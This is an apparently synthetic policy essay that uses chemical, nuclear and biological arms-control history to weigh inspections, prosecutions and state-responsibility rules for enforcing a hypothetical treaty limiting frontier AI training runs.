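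Inspectors suspected early on that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. From 2014 a team compared Syria's documents with samples, interviews and site visits, and it raised 26 discrepancies over the next ten years. Syria responded by amending its declaration 20 times, admitting to another production facility, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. But 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved when Assad's government fell in December 2024. Although the OPCW had good grounds for suspicion throughout, it could not find out how much was missing.

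The attacks were harder to hide. Survivors and doctors described them, and laboratories found traces of the poisons. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held Assad's government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Russia ended the investigators' mandate that autumn with a Security Council veto. The OPCW then set up its own team to identify those responsible, but the government refused to let it in.

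The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and bombed other sites with Britain and France in 2018 after another chemical attack. In 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote in the organisation, which they had never done to any country before. None of this harmed Assad as much as losing the civil war would have, and he seems to have thought the weapons helped him win it. In the earlier model, G was his survival, and L was the damage to a few bases and the loss of Syria's vote.

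Most of the missing material came to light only under Syria's new government. OPCW (2026) reported in March 2026 that inspectors had visited 20 locations, collected 19 samples and received 34 boxes of official documents since March 2025. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The government corrected the declaration in June by adding a production facility, two storage sites and more munitions. It also holds 18 suspects, including senior officers, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

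Syria regained its OPCW vote in July, and in August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs while inspectors watched. The search continues, and in early November an OPCW team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

Libya under Muammar Gaddafi also left mustard-gas shells out of its declaration. The new government reported them in 2011, after rebels had overthrown him. In 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Months later, Sergei Skripal was attacked with Novichok in England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies the accusation.

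### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention has a stronger tool for such cases, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, at short notice, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

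No state has requested a challenge inspection in nearly 30 years. Scher, who proposes short-notice search warrants for AI projects modeled on these inspections, noted in 2026 that the right was still unused. A government that requests an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating, may have to reveal what its spies know, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The target might also demand an inspection in return. In Syria's case, its opponents could use investigations the OPCW already had under way, and a challenge inspection would still have depended on Assad's soldiers letting the team through.

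The right to inspect is also limited. The accused state can keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and it can keep some areas closed to protect secrets. The American law of 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A forbidden training run on a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could finish within 108 hours, with a day and a half left to delete the evidence.

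### Deterred, or never tempted

The industry's clean record might mean that the threat of inspection works. A typical plant can expect only one announced visit in 32 years, but the penalty for cheating is far larger than the likely gain. Suppose a company with a business worth $10 billion could earn $50 million by secretly making a nerve agent, and would lose both the business and the $50 million if caught. A 0.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A 3% chance of inspection would therefore be enough if inspectors noticed the offence at least one time in six.

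The other reading of these findings is that hardly any company was ever tempted to cheat. Nerve gas has no lawful market, and its few possible buyers are governments and terrorists. The errors inspectors find save a company or a ministry some trouble, and the penalties for them are small. The record is worse where the temptation was greater. Syria kept part of its arsenal, a cult that wanted sarin made it, and some exporters sold ingredients to weapons programmes that paid well.

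Both explanations predict that large chemical companies will behave well, so we can't tell from their good behaviour which is right. I think lack of temptation explains more of it, mainly because these companies had little interest in making chemical weapons before inspections began.

AI developers would be in a very different position from chemical companies, which could give up nerve agents and go on selling paint. A frontier developer would be tempted to break the agreement from the first day, because it would have to stop training more capable models, which is its main business and the reason investors fund it. Scher expects that it could at least keep offering its existing models.

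The OPCW's inspection rates would not be enough by themselves to deter AI developers. Suppose the hypothetical developer with a $5 billion gain would lose that gain if caught, and every inspection of a guilty company exposed the violation. If the developer had a 3.1% chance of being inspected each year, as most chemical plants do, deterring it would require a further loss of about $157 billion. The required loss would be about $22 billion at the 18% rate for Schedule 2 facilities and about $8 billion at the 39% rate for Schedule 1 facilities. The $50 billion loss from the earlier example would be enough only at the two higher rates.

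An AI inspectorate could reach much higher inspection rates because it would have few developers to watch. The OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days on industry in 2024. The same effort divided among 20 developers would give each about 111 inspector-days a year. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside the riskiest organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

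Several parts of the Convention would carry over easily to AI. Legislators could set reporting thresholds in computing operations instead of tonnes, require licences for the most dangerous work and punish false declarations. A ban on chip sales to non-members would give companies a reason to want their governments in the agreement, as the trade rule did for American chemical exporters. AI developers could also help design the inspections.

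Trade secrets would be harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones. An inspector at a chemical plant can often confirm that a reactor is not making sarin without learning how the company makes its products. An inspector looking for forbidden AI research might have to read the training code, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. The AI screening tools that Scher favours could let human inspectors learn whether the code breaks the rules without learning anything else about it, but inspectors would need to be sure that the tools had checked all of the code and that nobody had tricked the tools. Unless developers trusted such a system, they might well fight the inspections as the drug companies did.

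## How firms that supplied foreign weapons programmes were punished

In the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed inspections of chemical plants, Western companies sold Libya and Iraq much of what they needed to make poison gas. Others equipped Libya's nuclear programme and the Soviet navy. Courts could not easily try the governments that placed the orders, so prosecutors went after the suppliers. A company that secretly helped a foreign state's AI project would be in a similar position, and these trials give some idea of how soon it would be caught and what it would lose.

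### Imhausen-Chemie and Libya

In November 1984 the West German company Imhausen-Chemie agreed to supply a Hong Kong firm, Pen Tsao, with plans and know-how for a pharmaceutical factory. Pen Tsao was a front, and the factory was at Rabta in Libya. According to TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*, the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, admitted at his trial that he soon realised the plant would make nerve gas. He carried on and made $12 million on a contract worth $150 million. JTA's *West German gets five year sentence for helping Libya with chemical plant* puts his untaxed profit at $16 million and reports that he would not say whether he had known what the plant was for.

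The first warning came within eight months. According to Bundesregierung (1989), the West German government's report to parliament, the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip on 5 July 1985 that named Imhausen and gave Libya as the real destination. Specialists on the project had become suspicious because the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones and kept the site secret. The export office found that Imhausen had not applied for a licence, and the foreign intelligence service, the BND, replied that glass pipes proved nothing. The report records no further inquiry into the company for almost three years.

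In August 1987 the BND identified the Libyan factory from satellite pictures, and in May 1988 the American embassy gave the foreign ministry a note naming Imhausen. The finance ministry, which was in charge of customs, decided not to audit the company because the note lacked specifics about what the company had exported. Customs began a covert inquiry that August, after another tip from an allied service. By then, according to a BND source, Imhausen's staff had moved documents abroad because a New York Times article about the plant had alarmed them. In November the director of the CIA briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in person. Auditors finally visited Imhausen on 2 January 1989, when press reports were about to make secrecy impossible. Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January, three and a half years after the Moscow tip.

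At first the auditors found nothing illegal. Imhausen did not need a licence to export plans and know-how, and it was not a crime for a German to help build a poison-gas plant abroad. Hippenstiel-Imhausen eventually confessed to illegally selling equipment and chemicals to Libya, and in June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years for export offences and tax fraud. TIME reported that gaps in the law had prevented prosecutors from bringing a more serious charge. Libya went on to make mustard gas at Rabta.

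Senator Jesse Helms accused the West German government of ignoring what it knew. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), he counted 24 BND reports on Libya's chemical weapons between 1980 and the start of 1989, and argued that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The government had already said in its report to parliament that it had never tolerated such sales and that the early tips were too vague to act on. The second claim was reasonable for most of the 24 reports, which described Libya's efforts without naming a German supplier. But the Moscow tip correctly identified the company, the cover story and the country. It also mentioned a state-owned German firm, and by November 1988 the BND believed that the state-owned Salzgitter group had supplied plans for the plant.

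Three of Imhausen's employees stood trial in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reported that the chief chemist, Eugen Lang, received 16 months in prison and a fine of more than $100,000. JTA's *Executive admits he knew in 1986 firm helped Libya with poison gas* reported that he had known the project's purpose since 1986 and had received a bonus of about $130,000, which he gave away in court. If he would have paid $200,000 to avoid prison, his total penalty was equivalent to about $300,000, and he would have broken even at a detection probability of 130/(130 + 300), or about 0.30. The $200,000 is an assumption, but both the gain and the loss are known in few of these cases.

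### Frans van Anraat and Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make both ink and mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population. Prosecutors said more than 800 tons of the chemical ended up on the battlefield (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Van Anraat kept supplying Iraq even after a gas attack on the Kurds in 1988 (JURIST, *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier*, 2009).

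American customs officers found him while investigating Alcolac, a Baltimore company that made thiodiglycol. American prosecutors charged him in 1989 and Italian police arrested him at their request, but he was soon free and fled to Iraq. He lived there until the American invasion of 2003, then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him the following year.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted the Dutch businessman Van Anraat, who had sold chemicals to Iraq, of complicity in war crimes. It sentenced him to 15 years, the maximum available to it, which the judge said was not enough, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. An appeals court raised the sentence to 17 years and described him as "driven by naked greed", in a ruling quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007). The Supreme Court then reduced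 it to 16 and a half. Both lower courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. In 2013 a civil court also ordered him to pay €25,000 to each of 16 victims, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*, published by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them.

Frans van Anraat's sentence was more than three times as long as Hippenstiel-Imhausen's because the Dutch court punished him for what Iraq did with the chemicals, not merely for breaking export rules. Prosecutors could charge him with this only because Iraq had used the gas and they could prove he knew it would. An AI agreement is meant to stop a dangerous project before it harms anyone, so prosecutors enforcing it would usually have to rely on the lesser charge of breaking the rules.

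The delay also reduced the deterrent. Van Anraat's first verdict came 17 years after his last sales. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a prison term that starts in 17 years counts for about a fifth as much as one that starts now.

### The record of eight cases

The table gives the number of years from the first and last known sales to the verdict, so a range of two to five means the verdict came two years after the last sale and five years after the first.

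| Supplier | Goods and buyer | Who discovered the sale | Years from sale to verdict | Sentence | Known profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imhausen-Chemie, West Germany | Poison-gas plant for Libya | A source of the Moscow embassy, then allied intelligence | 5 to 6, from the contract | 5 years for its head | $12–16 million |
| Frans van Anraat, Netherlands | Mustard-gas ingredient for Iraq | US Customs | 17 to 19 | 16.5 years | Unknown |
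| Alcolac, United States | Mustard-gas ingredient for Iran and Iraq | US Customs | 1 to 2, to its plea deal | Fine of up to $993,300 | Unknown |
| Toshiba Machine, Japan | Machines for cutting submarine propellers, for the Soviet Union | An employee of a trading company | 4 to 7 | Fine of about $15,700; suspended terms for two managers | Unknown |
| The Tinner family, Switzerland | Nuclear equipment for Libya | The CIA | About 9 or more | 50 and 41 months for two sons; suspended term for the father | Unknown |
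| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Uranium-enrichment equipment for Libya | Reportedly American and German intelligence | 5 to 9 | 5.5 years | Unknown |
| Three Belgian firms | Sarin ingredient for Syria | Apparently the Dutch authorities | 2 to 5 | €200,000 in fines actually payable; short terms for two managers | Unknown |
| Matrix Churchill, Britain | Machine tools for Iraqi munitions | The British government already knew | At least 2 | None | Unknown |

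Foreign officials made or shared the discovery in five of the eight cases. Intelligence was often good enough to identify the supplier but not to convict it. In November 1988 the BND considered its information on Imhausen reliable, but said that no court could use it without endangering the source. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a spy agency exposed a company, unless inspectors could then collect evidence that the agency would let a court see.

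The quickest case was Alcolac's, in which the home country's own customs officers found the sale. They noticed vague wording about the destination in the company's shipping records, according to JTA's *U.S. firms linked to shipment of lethal chemicals to Mideast*. Two shipments totalling 90 tons had already gone through, but they filled the third with water. This led them to six other illegal shipments to Iran or Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*, and Alcolac agreed to plead guilty to one offence.

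Toshiba Machine received the lightest penalty relative to the value of its sales. It sold the Soviet Union machines that could make submarine propellers quieter, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The first four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, so even a 1% profit on them would have been 11 times the fine. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the police made any arrests, so the court could punish only later sales of parts and software. The United States then imposed a much more serious penalty, banning Toshiba Machine's products for three years.

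The Belgian companies had sent Syria isopropanol, an ingredient of both paint remover and sarin, without the licence that European sanctions had required since 2013. Before the trial, they said they hadn't known of the rule and alleged that customs officials had known of the exports (RNZ, 2018). In February 2019 the court in Antwerp fined them more than €900,000 but suspended most of it, according to figures in Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019). Anex Customs received the largest fine, but it had gone bankrupt in 2017 (Bellingcat, *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria*, 2018). It was probably judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, so the size of its fine made little difference.

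Lerch could have received 15 years in prison. The court sentenced him to five and a half years after he confessed, and released him immediately because of the time he had already spent in custody, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice*.

### Matrix Churchill

In June 1990 British customs officers raided Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry that an Iraqi-controlled company had bought three years earlier. Prosecutors accused three executives of deceiving the Department of Trade and Industry about the purpose of the company's tools to obtain export licences. The case covered machine tools for making shell fuses, which Iraq had ordered through a Chilean company, and tools for another Iraqi weapons project, according to HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996).

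The department had signed the licences knowing that the tools were for fuses, according to *Shameful affair that exposed a secret world* (2010). The managing director, Paul Henderson, had also been reporting on Iraq to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Official guidelines barred sales that would significantly strengthen Iraq or Iran in their war. After the 1988 ceasefire, ministers relaxed the policy without telling Parliament.

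Four ministers then signed certificates to keep government documents from the defence. One of them, Michael Heseltine, at first refused because he thought no rational person would want to withhold the papers, according to The Irish Times' *Sir Nicholas Lyell*. The judge overruled the certificates. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, told the court he had encouraged the company to ignore the military use of its machines, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. All three defendants went free.

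The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers* reported that an official inquiry by Sir Richard Scott, a judge, cleared ministers in 1996 of conspiring to send innocent men to jail. His report still criticised their conduct at length. Customs had brought the case on its own, over actions that other parts of the government had approved.

Under an AI agreement, a developer could use the same defence if an official had privately approved a forbidden training run. National law could limit the defence by recognising only written permissions that the regulator had shared with the agreement's other members. Officials who wanted the run would then have to approve it openly or leave the developer exposed to prosecution.

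### The Tinners' missing files

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked for Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose smuggling network supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea with nuclear technology. In 2003 the Tinners signed a contract with the CIA to help expose the network, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *European Court of Human Rights Rejects Tinners Appeal*. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme at the end of that year. German police arrested Urs in October 2004, and the Swiss arrested his father and brother.

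Swiss prosecutors argued that helping the CIA did not excuse the Tinner family's earlier work for Libya. DW (2012) reported that the United States lobbied Switzerland not to charge the Tinners and to destroy sensitive evidence. In 2007 the Swiss government cancelled an investigation into the family's work for the CIA and ordered the destruction of the files. The public learned of this only in May 2008, when the Swiss president said the files had included detailed plans for nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Wonk (2008).

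Keeping bomb designs in a court archive was dangerous, but destroying the files also removed evidence about the Tinners and the CIA. An investigating magistrate recovered copies of some files, but others were permanently lost, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case*. Khan tried to use the loss to his advantage, claiming the missing papers would have helped prove his innocence.

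In September 2012 the Tinners pleaded guilty under a bargain that the judges accepted reluctantly, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. The sons' sentences were shorter than the time they had already spent in custody, and the family's cooperation with the CIA counted in their favour under the bargain, according to Jordans and Keaten in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*. Once the judgment was final, the government destroyed almost all of the remaining copies.

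Light sentences for the Tinners may have been justified, because stopping Khan's network mattered far more than punishing three engineers. Like immunity for members of a cartel, such a deal lowers the penalty but makes discovery more likely. An AI agreement could set the terms of these deals in advance, so that insiders would know what they would receive and an intelligence agency would have less reason to interfere with a trial later.

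### Germany's new export law

Germany had tightened its export rules once before the Rabta scandal. In the early 1980s the German firms Karl Kolb and Pilot Plant supplied equipment that Iraq used in its chemical weapons complex near Samarra. The firms said it was for pesticides. At the time exporters needed a licence only for equipment specially designed to make poison gas, so this explanation helped the firms avoid the requirement. In August 1984 the government extended the requirement to any chemical plant equipment suitable for making poison gas, according to the Bundesregierung. The new rule did not cover plans and know-how, which Imhausen agreed to sell three months later.

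After Rabta, parliament made it a crime for Germans to help make chemical weapons anywhere in the world, normally punishable by at least two years in prison. It also increased the penalties for illegal exports and let courts confiscate all the proceeds of an illegal sale, not just the profit. In 1992 the government opened a separate export-control office. The main remaining weakness was that officials could check few exports closely because there were so many. West Germany alone had sent about 15 million shipments a year in the late 1980s.

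German suppliers continued to appear in court. Three men earned 12 million marks (more than €6 million) by supplying Libya with poison-gas equipment and other goods during the 1990s, according to DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008). Two of them went to prison in 1997. The third hid in Lebanon until 2006 and received a suspended sentence and a €20,000 fine in 2008. Lerch's deliveries to Libya also came after the reform.

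Other cases ended with heavier penalties. In 2009, a court in Koblenz sentenced a businessman to six years in prison and took €705,000 from him for selling Iran 16 tonnes of graphite suitable for missiles, according to The Local's *Man gets six years for selling missile material to Iran* (2009). The verdict came two to four years after the sales. But a Frankfurt court gave a man who had brokered equipment for Iran's nuclear programme only a 22-month suspended sentence, according to Albright and Walrond's *Decision Reached on Vanaki Case*.

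The reform made it easier to punish suppliers, but these cases cannot show whether it reduced illegal sales, because stricter laws and more investigators would lead to more convictions even if fewer people were breaking the rules. The later defendants in these cases were mostly individual traders and engineers, whereas the Rabta case involved an established chemical company. Larger firms may have become more careful, but a handful of trials is too few to tell.

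### Sales that never reached a court

The table includes only sales that someone discovered and prosecutors thought they could prove. If most suppliers escaped notice, the deterrent was much weaker than the table suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years. None of those sales is in the table. These cases also leave out companies that refused orders because they feared prison, so we can't tell from them how well the threat worked on such companies.

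Governments sometimes spare suppliers public exposure by withholding their names. According to the questions printed in *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme in Irak und Syrien* (Bundesregierung, 2015), the German foreign ministry had refused to identify companies that helped build Syria's chemical weapons programme, on the grounds that publicity could have serious consequences for them.

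## When a state shields a firm or directs it to break the agreement

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into whether the arms maker BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism, and the office's director said continuing would endanger national security. Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that he had acted lawfully. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to misleading the American government about its anti-bribery controls and paid $400 million.

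Britain shielded BAE by declining to pursue it over these payments, but nobody accused Britain of directing BAE to make them. A developer whose government shields it or directs it to break an AI agreement has less to fear at home, and a directed developer may lose more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

### What happens to each deterrent

| Deterrent | Firm its state shields | Firm its state directs |
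|---|---|---|
| Fines | None, or a token fine, at home; foreign courts can reach only foreign assets | The state can refund a foreign fine, and may fine the firm for refusing |
| Prison | Managers risk arrest only when they travel | Managers who refuse may risk prison at home |
| Loss of licence | The firm keeps its home market but can lose foreign ones | Refusal may cost the firm its home licence or government contracts |
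| Refusal by suppliers | Domestic suppliers have little to fear; foreign ones may still refuse | The state can order domestic suppliers to cooperate |
| Reports by insiders | The home regulator ignores them, but foreign inspectors or the press may not | Disclosure may become a crime |

The hypothetical developer had $50 billion of business, with $25 billion of it in the United States and $5 billion in countries outside the agreement. If the United States shielded it, the other members could take away at most $20 billion. The developer would also keep its $5 billion gain, because no one in the United States would make it delete the model. Its break-even detection probability would be 5/20, or 0.25, compared with 0.10 when every member excluded it. If the other members acted on only one discovery in five, even certain detection would not deter the developer.

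Suppose instead that the American government ordered the training run, and the developer would lose its $25 billion of American business if it refused. Obeying would then be worth $30 billion to the developer, while foreign governments could still take only $20 billion from it, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it.

American law already punishes companies for refusing some government demands. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company fill the government's orders before those of other customers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A large developer would probably worry more about losing government contracts, as Anthropic risked in its dispute with the Department of Defense.

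### Protection under American law

The government contractor defence comes from a case about David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash off Virginia in 1983. His family blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer owes no damages under state law for the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. Without the last condition, companies would have had a reason to hide risks. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect.

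The Court refused to extend this protection in April 2026. A suicide bomber had wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at a base in Afghanistan, and Hencely sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber. The Court held, six to three, that contractors have the protection only when their conduct can count as the government's own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). Fluor had allegedly ignored the military's instructions to supervise its workers. The dissenters feared that such suits would let courts second-guess military decisions.

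A developer that trained a forbidden model to the government's specifications might therefore have a defence against a claim under state law, such as the nuisance claim in California's suit against OpenAI. It would not have this defence if the government had merely tolerated the training. The defence covers only civil claims, so a prosecutor could still bring charges.

The Defense Production Act offers broader protection. Nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, according to the statute's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The Energy Department's rules contain the same protection, in eCFR's *Protection against claims*. A president could therefore order a developer to carry out a forbidden run, and the developer could escape a fine even if the courts later struck the order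 down. It is less clear whether "penalties" would include prison. Congress could exclude oversized training runs from this immunity when it implements the agreement.

The government can also keep evidence out of a civil case by invoking the state secrets privilege, if disclosure would harm national security. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed on this ground a suit by five men who alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The court never decided whether this was true. The privilege belongs to the government, so a firm benefits only as long as the government wants to protect it. In a criminal case, a judge can dismiss charges if the government refuses to release secrets that the defence needs. Evidence that officials approved the conduct can also cause a prosecution to collapse, as it did in the Matrix Churchill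 case.

A presidential pardon can spare a manager from punishment even if prosecutors have all the evidence. The president can pardon a federal crime before anyone brings charges, but not before the crime takes place, and cannot pardon crimes under state or foreign law. In 2025 President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, who had already served four months in prison. He also pardoned the company behind another cryptocurrency exchange, BitMEX, which faced a $100 million fine. In the earlier example, a manager with a $20 million bonus to gain would have paid $50 million to avoid prison. If the manager saw an 80% chance of a pardon, the expected cost of a sentence would fall to $10 million, and the break-even detection probability would rise from 0.29 to 0.67. A manager who relied on a pardon would also have to trust that the president would still be in office and willing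 to grant it when it was needed.

### The Halkbank prosecution

Domestic immunities do not bind foreign courts, so another country can try to prosecute the firm. A state-owned firm may claim foreign sovereign immunity, which protects states from trial in other countries' courts. Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, claimed this immunity after American prosecutors charged it in 2019. They accused it of secretly moving $20 billion for Iran in breach of American sanctions, partly by turning oil revenue into gold and recording food shipments that never happened. Halkbank pleaded not guilty.

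The courts spent five years on the question of immunity. In April 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S. v. United States* (2023) that the statute protecting foreign states from civil suits does not cover criminal cases. But it sent the case back for further consideration of an older immunity under judge-made law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2023) noted that this left it uncertain whether prosecutors could charge foreign state companies at all. An appeals court rejected the older immunity in October 2024, and a year later the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

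Prosecutors had won the right to a trial, but it never took place. President Recep Tayyip Erdogan raised the case with President Trump at the White House in September 2025 and later said Trump had told him "the Halkbank problem is finished for us". Turkish officials had proposed paying about $100 million, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*. That would have been 0.5% of the money the bank had allegedly moved.

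Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime under a deal announced in March 2026. It promised to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and agreed to let the accounting firm Ernst & Young review its compliance. Jay Clayton, the chief prosecutor in Manhattan, defended the deal on foreign policy grounds, citing Turkey's help in freeing Israeli hostages from Gaza (Hürriyet Daily News, *Halkbank, US Justice Department agree to deferred prosecution*). American judges have little power to reject such agreements (Cohen, 2026, *Judge to weigh US deal to end Halkbank prosecution*). The judge dismissed the charges on 17 June, after a 90-day trial period (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank*).

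One of the bank's executives, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, did go to prison. Federal agents arrested him in New York in 2017, and a jury convicted him the following January. He served most of a 32-month sentence and returned in 2019 to Turkey, where the government soon put him in charge of the Istanbul stock exchange. A government that rewards people for serving a foreign sentence lowers L for the next executive it asks to break the rules. The American government dropped the case against the bank because it wanted Turkey's cooperation on other matters, and it would usually want far more from China than from Turkey.

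### When a firm's act counts as its state's

If courts cannot punish the firm, other governments may try to hold its state responsible. The usual rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them. The examples in the table assume an AI agreement that bans large training runs.

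| Rule | When the state is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | One of its own organs acts | An army laboratory trains a forbidden model |
| Article 5 | A body acts with governmental powers that the law has given it | A private auditor with legal power to license training runs approves a forbidden one |
| Article 8 | A person or group acts on its instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry tells a developer to exceed the limit |
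| Article 11 | It acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A president praises a firm's forbidden model and orders the firm to keep it running |
| Duty of due diligence | It fails to make a serious effort to prevent or stop the violation | A regulator ignores repeated warnings about a data centre |

Article 11 reflects a ruling about the American embassy in Tehran, which militant students occupied in November 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the initial attack was not Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. A government that shields a forbidden project could likewise become responsible for it, but it could avoid responsibility under this rule by saying nothing.

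Article 8 causes the most difficulty, because a state can control a firm to very different degrees. In 1986 the ICJ considered American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them and helped choose their targets. The court held the United States responsible for its own acts, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours, but not for the Contras' abuses of civilians, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

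The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in its 1999 judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that a state is responsible for an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group, which means helping to plan the group's operations in general as well as paying for them. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

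The choice of test could decide an AI case. Suppose a ministry funds a laboratory, owns a third of it and helps plan its research, but no document mentions the oversized training run. The ministry might have overall control, though it would be a stretch to apply a test for armies to a company. Under the stricter test, it would not have effective control unless someone could prove that it directed that run, and a careful government could make this hard to prove by giving its orders orally. According to the commission's commentary on its articles, a state-owned company's acts do not normally count as the state's unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to direct the conduct.

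If a state has a duty of due diligence, it can be held responsible for failing to try to prevent a breach, even when nobody can prove that it ordered one. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent it, because Serbia had influence over the killers and made no effort to use it. However, the court awarded Bosnia no compensation, since nobody could show that a serious effort by Serbia would have stopped the massacre.

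International judges have since said more about what this duty requires in opinions on climate change. According to a post published by Columbia Law School, a state cannot set its own standard of diligence, and courts judge the standard objectively, considering the science, international rules and the risk of harm. Even if courts took the milder reading of the MIRI draft's duty to "prevent" banned research, a state would break it by failing to act against a laboratory it knew about. The same rules would probably apply if AI agents carried out the research. In 2022, government experts agreed that states remain responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

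### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union used an apparently civilian organisation to hide the largest biological weapons programme in history. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three depositary states. The following year, Soviet leaders began to set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that developed vaccines, medicines and pesticides. Biopreparat did make some of these products, but it was run by a general and also did secret work for the defence ministry.

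Ken Alibek, deputy head of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, later said that it had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 employees, roughly half the staff of the Soviet programme. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. According to Alibek, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year of war.

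Biopreparat used its civilian products as a cover story for outsiders, and its managers gave many employees a different one, that the secret work was a defence against foreign biological weapons. Alibek himself believed that the United States also had a secret programme until December 1991, when he toured American laboratories with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of one.

Western governments had suspected a violation for years. American satellites photographed unusual buildings in the 1970s, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Biopreparat's true purpose became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. Biopreparat had by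 then been at work for about 15 years. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

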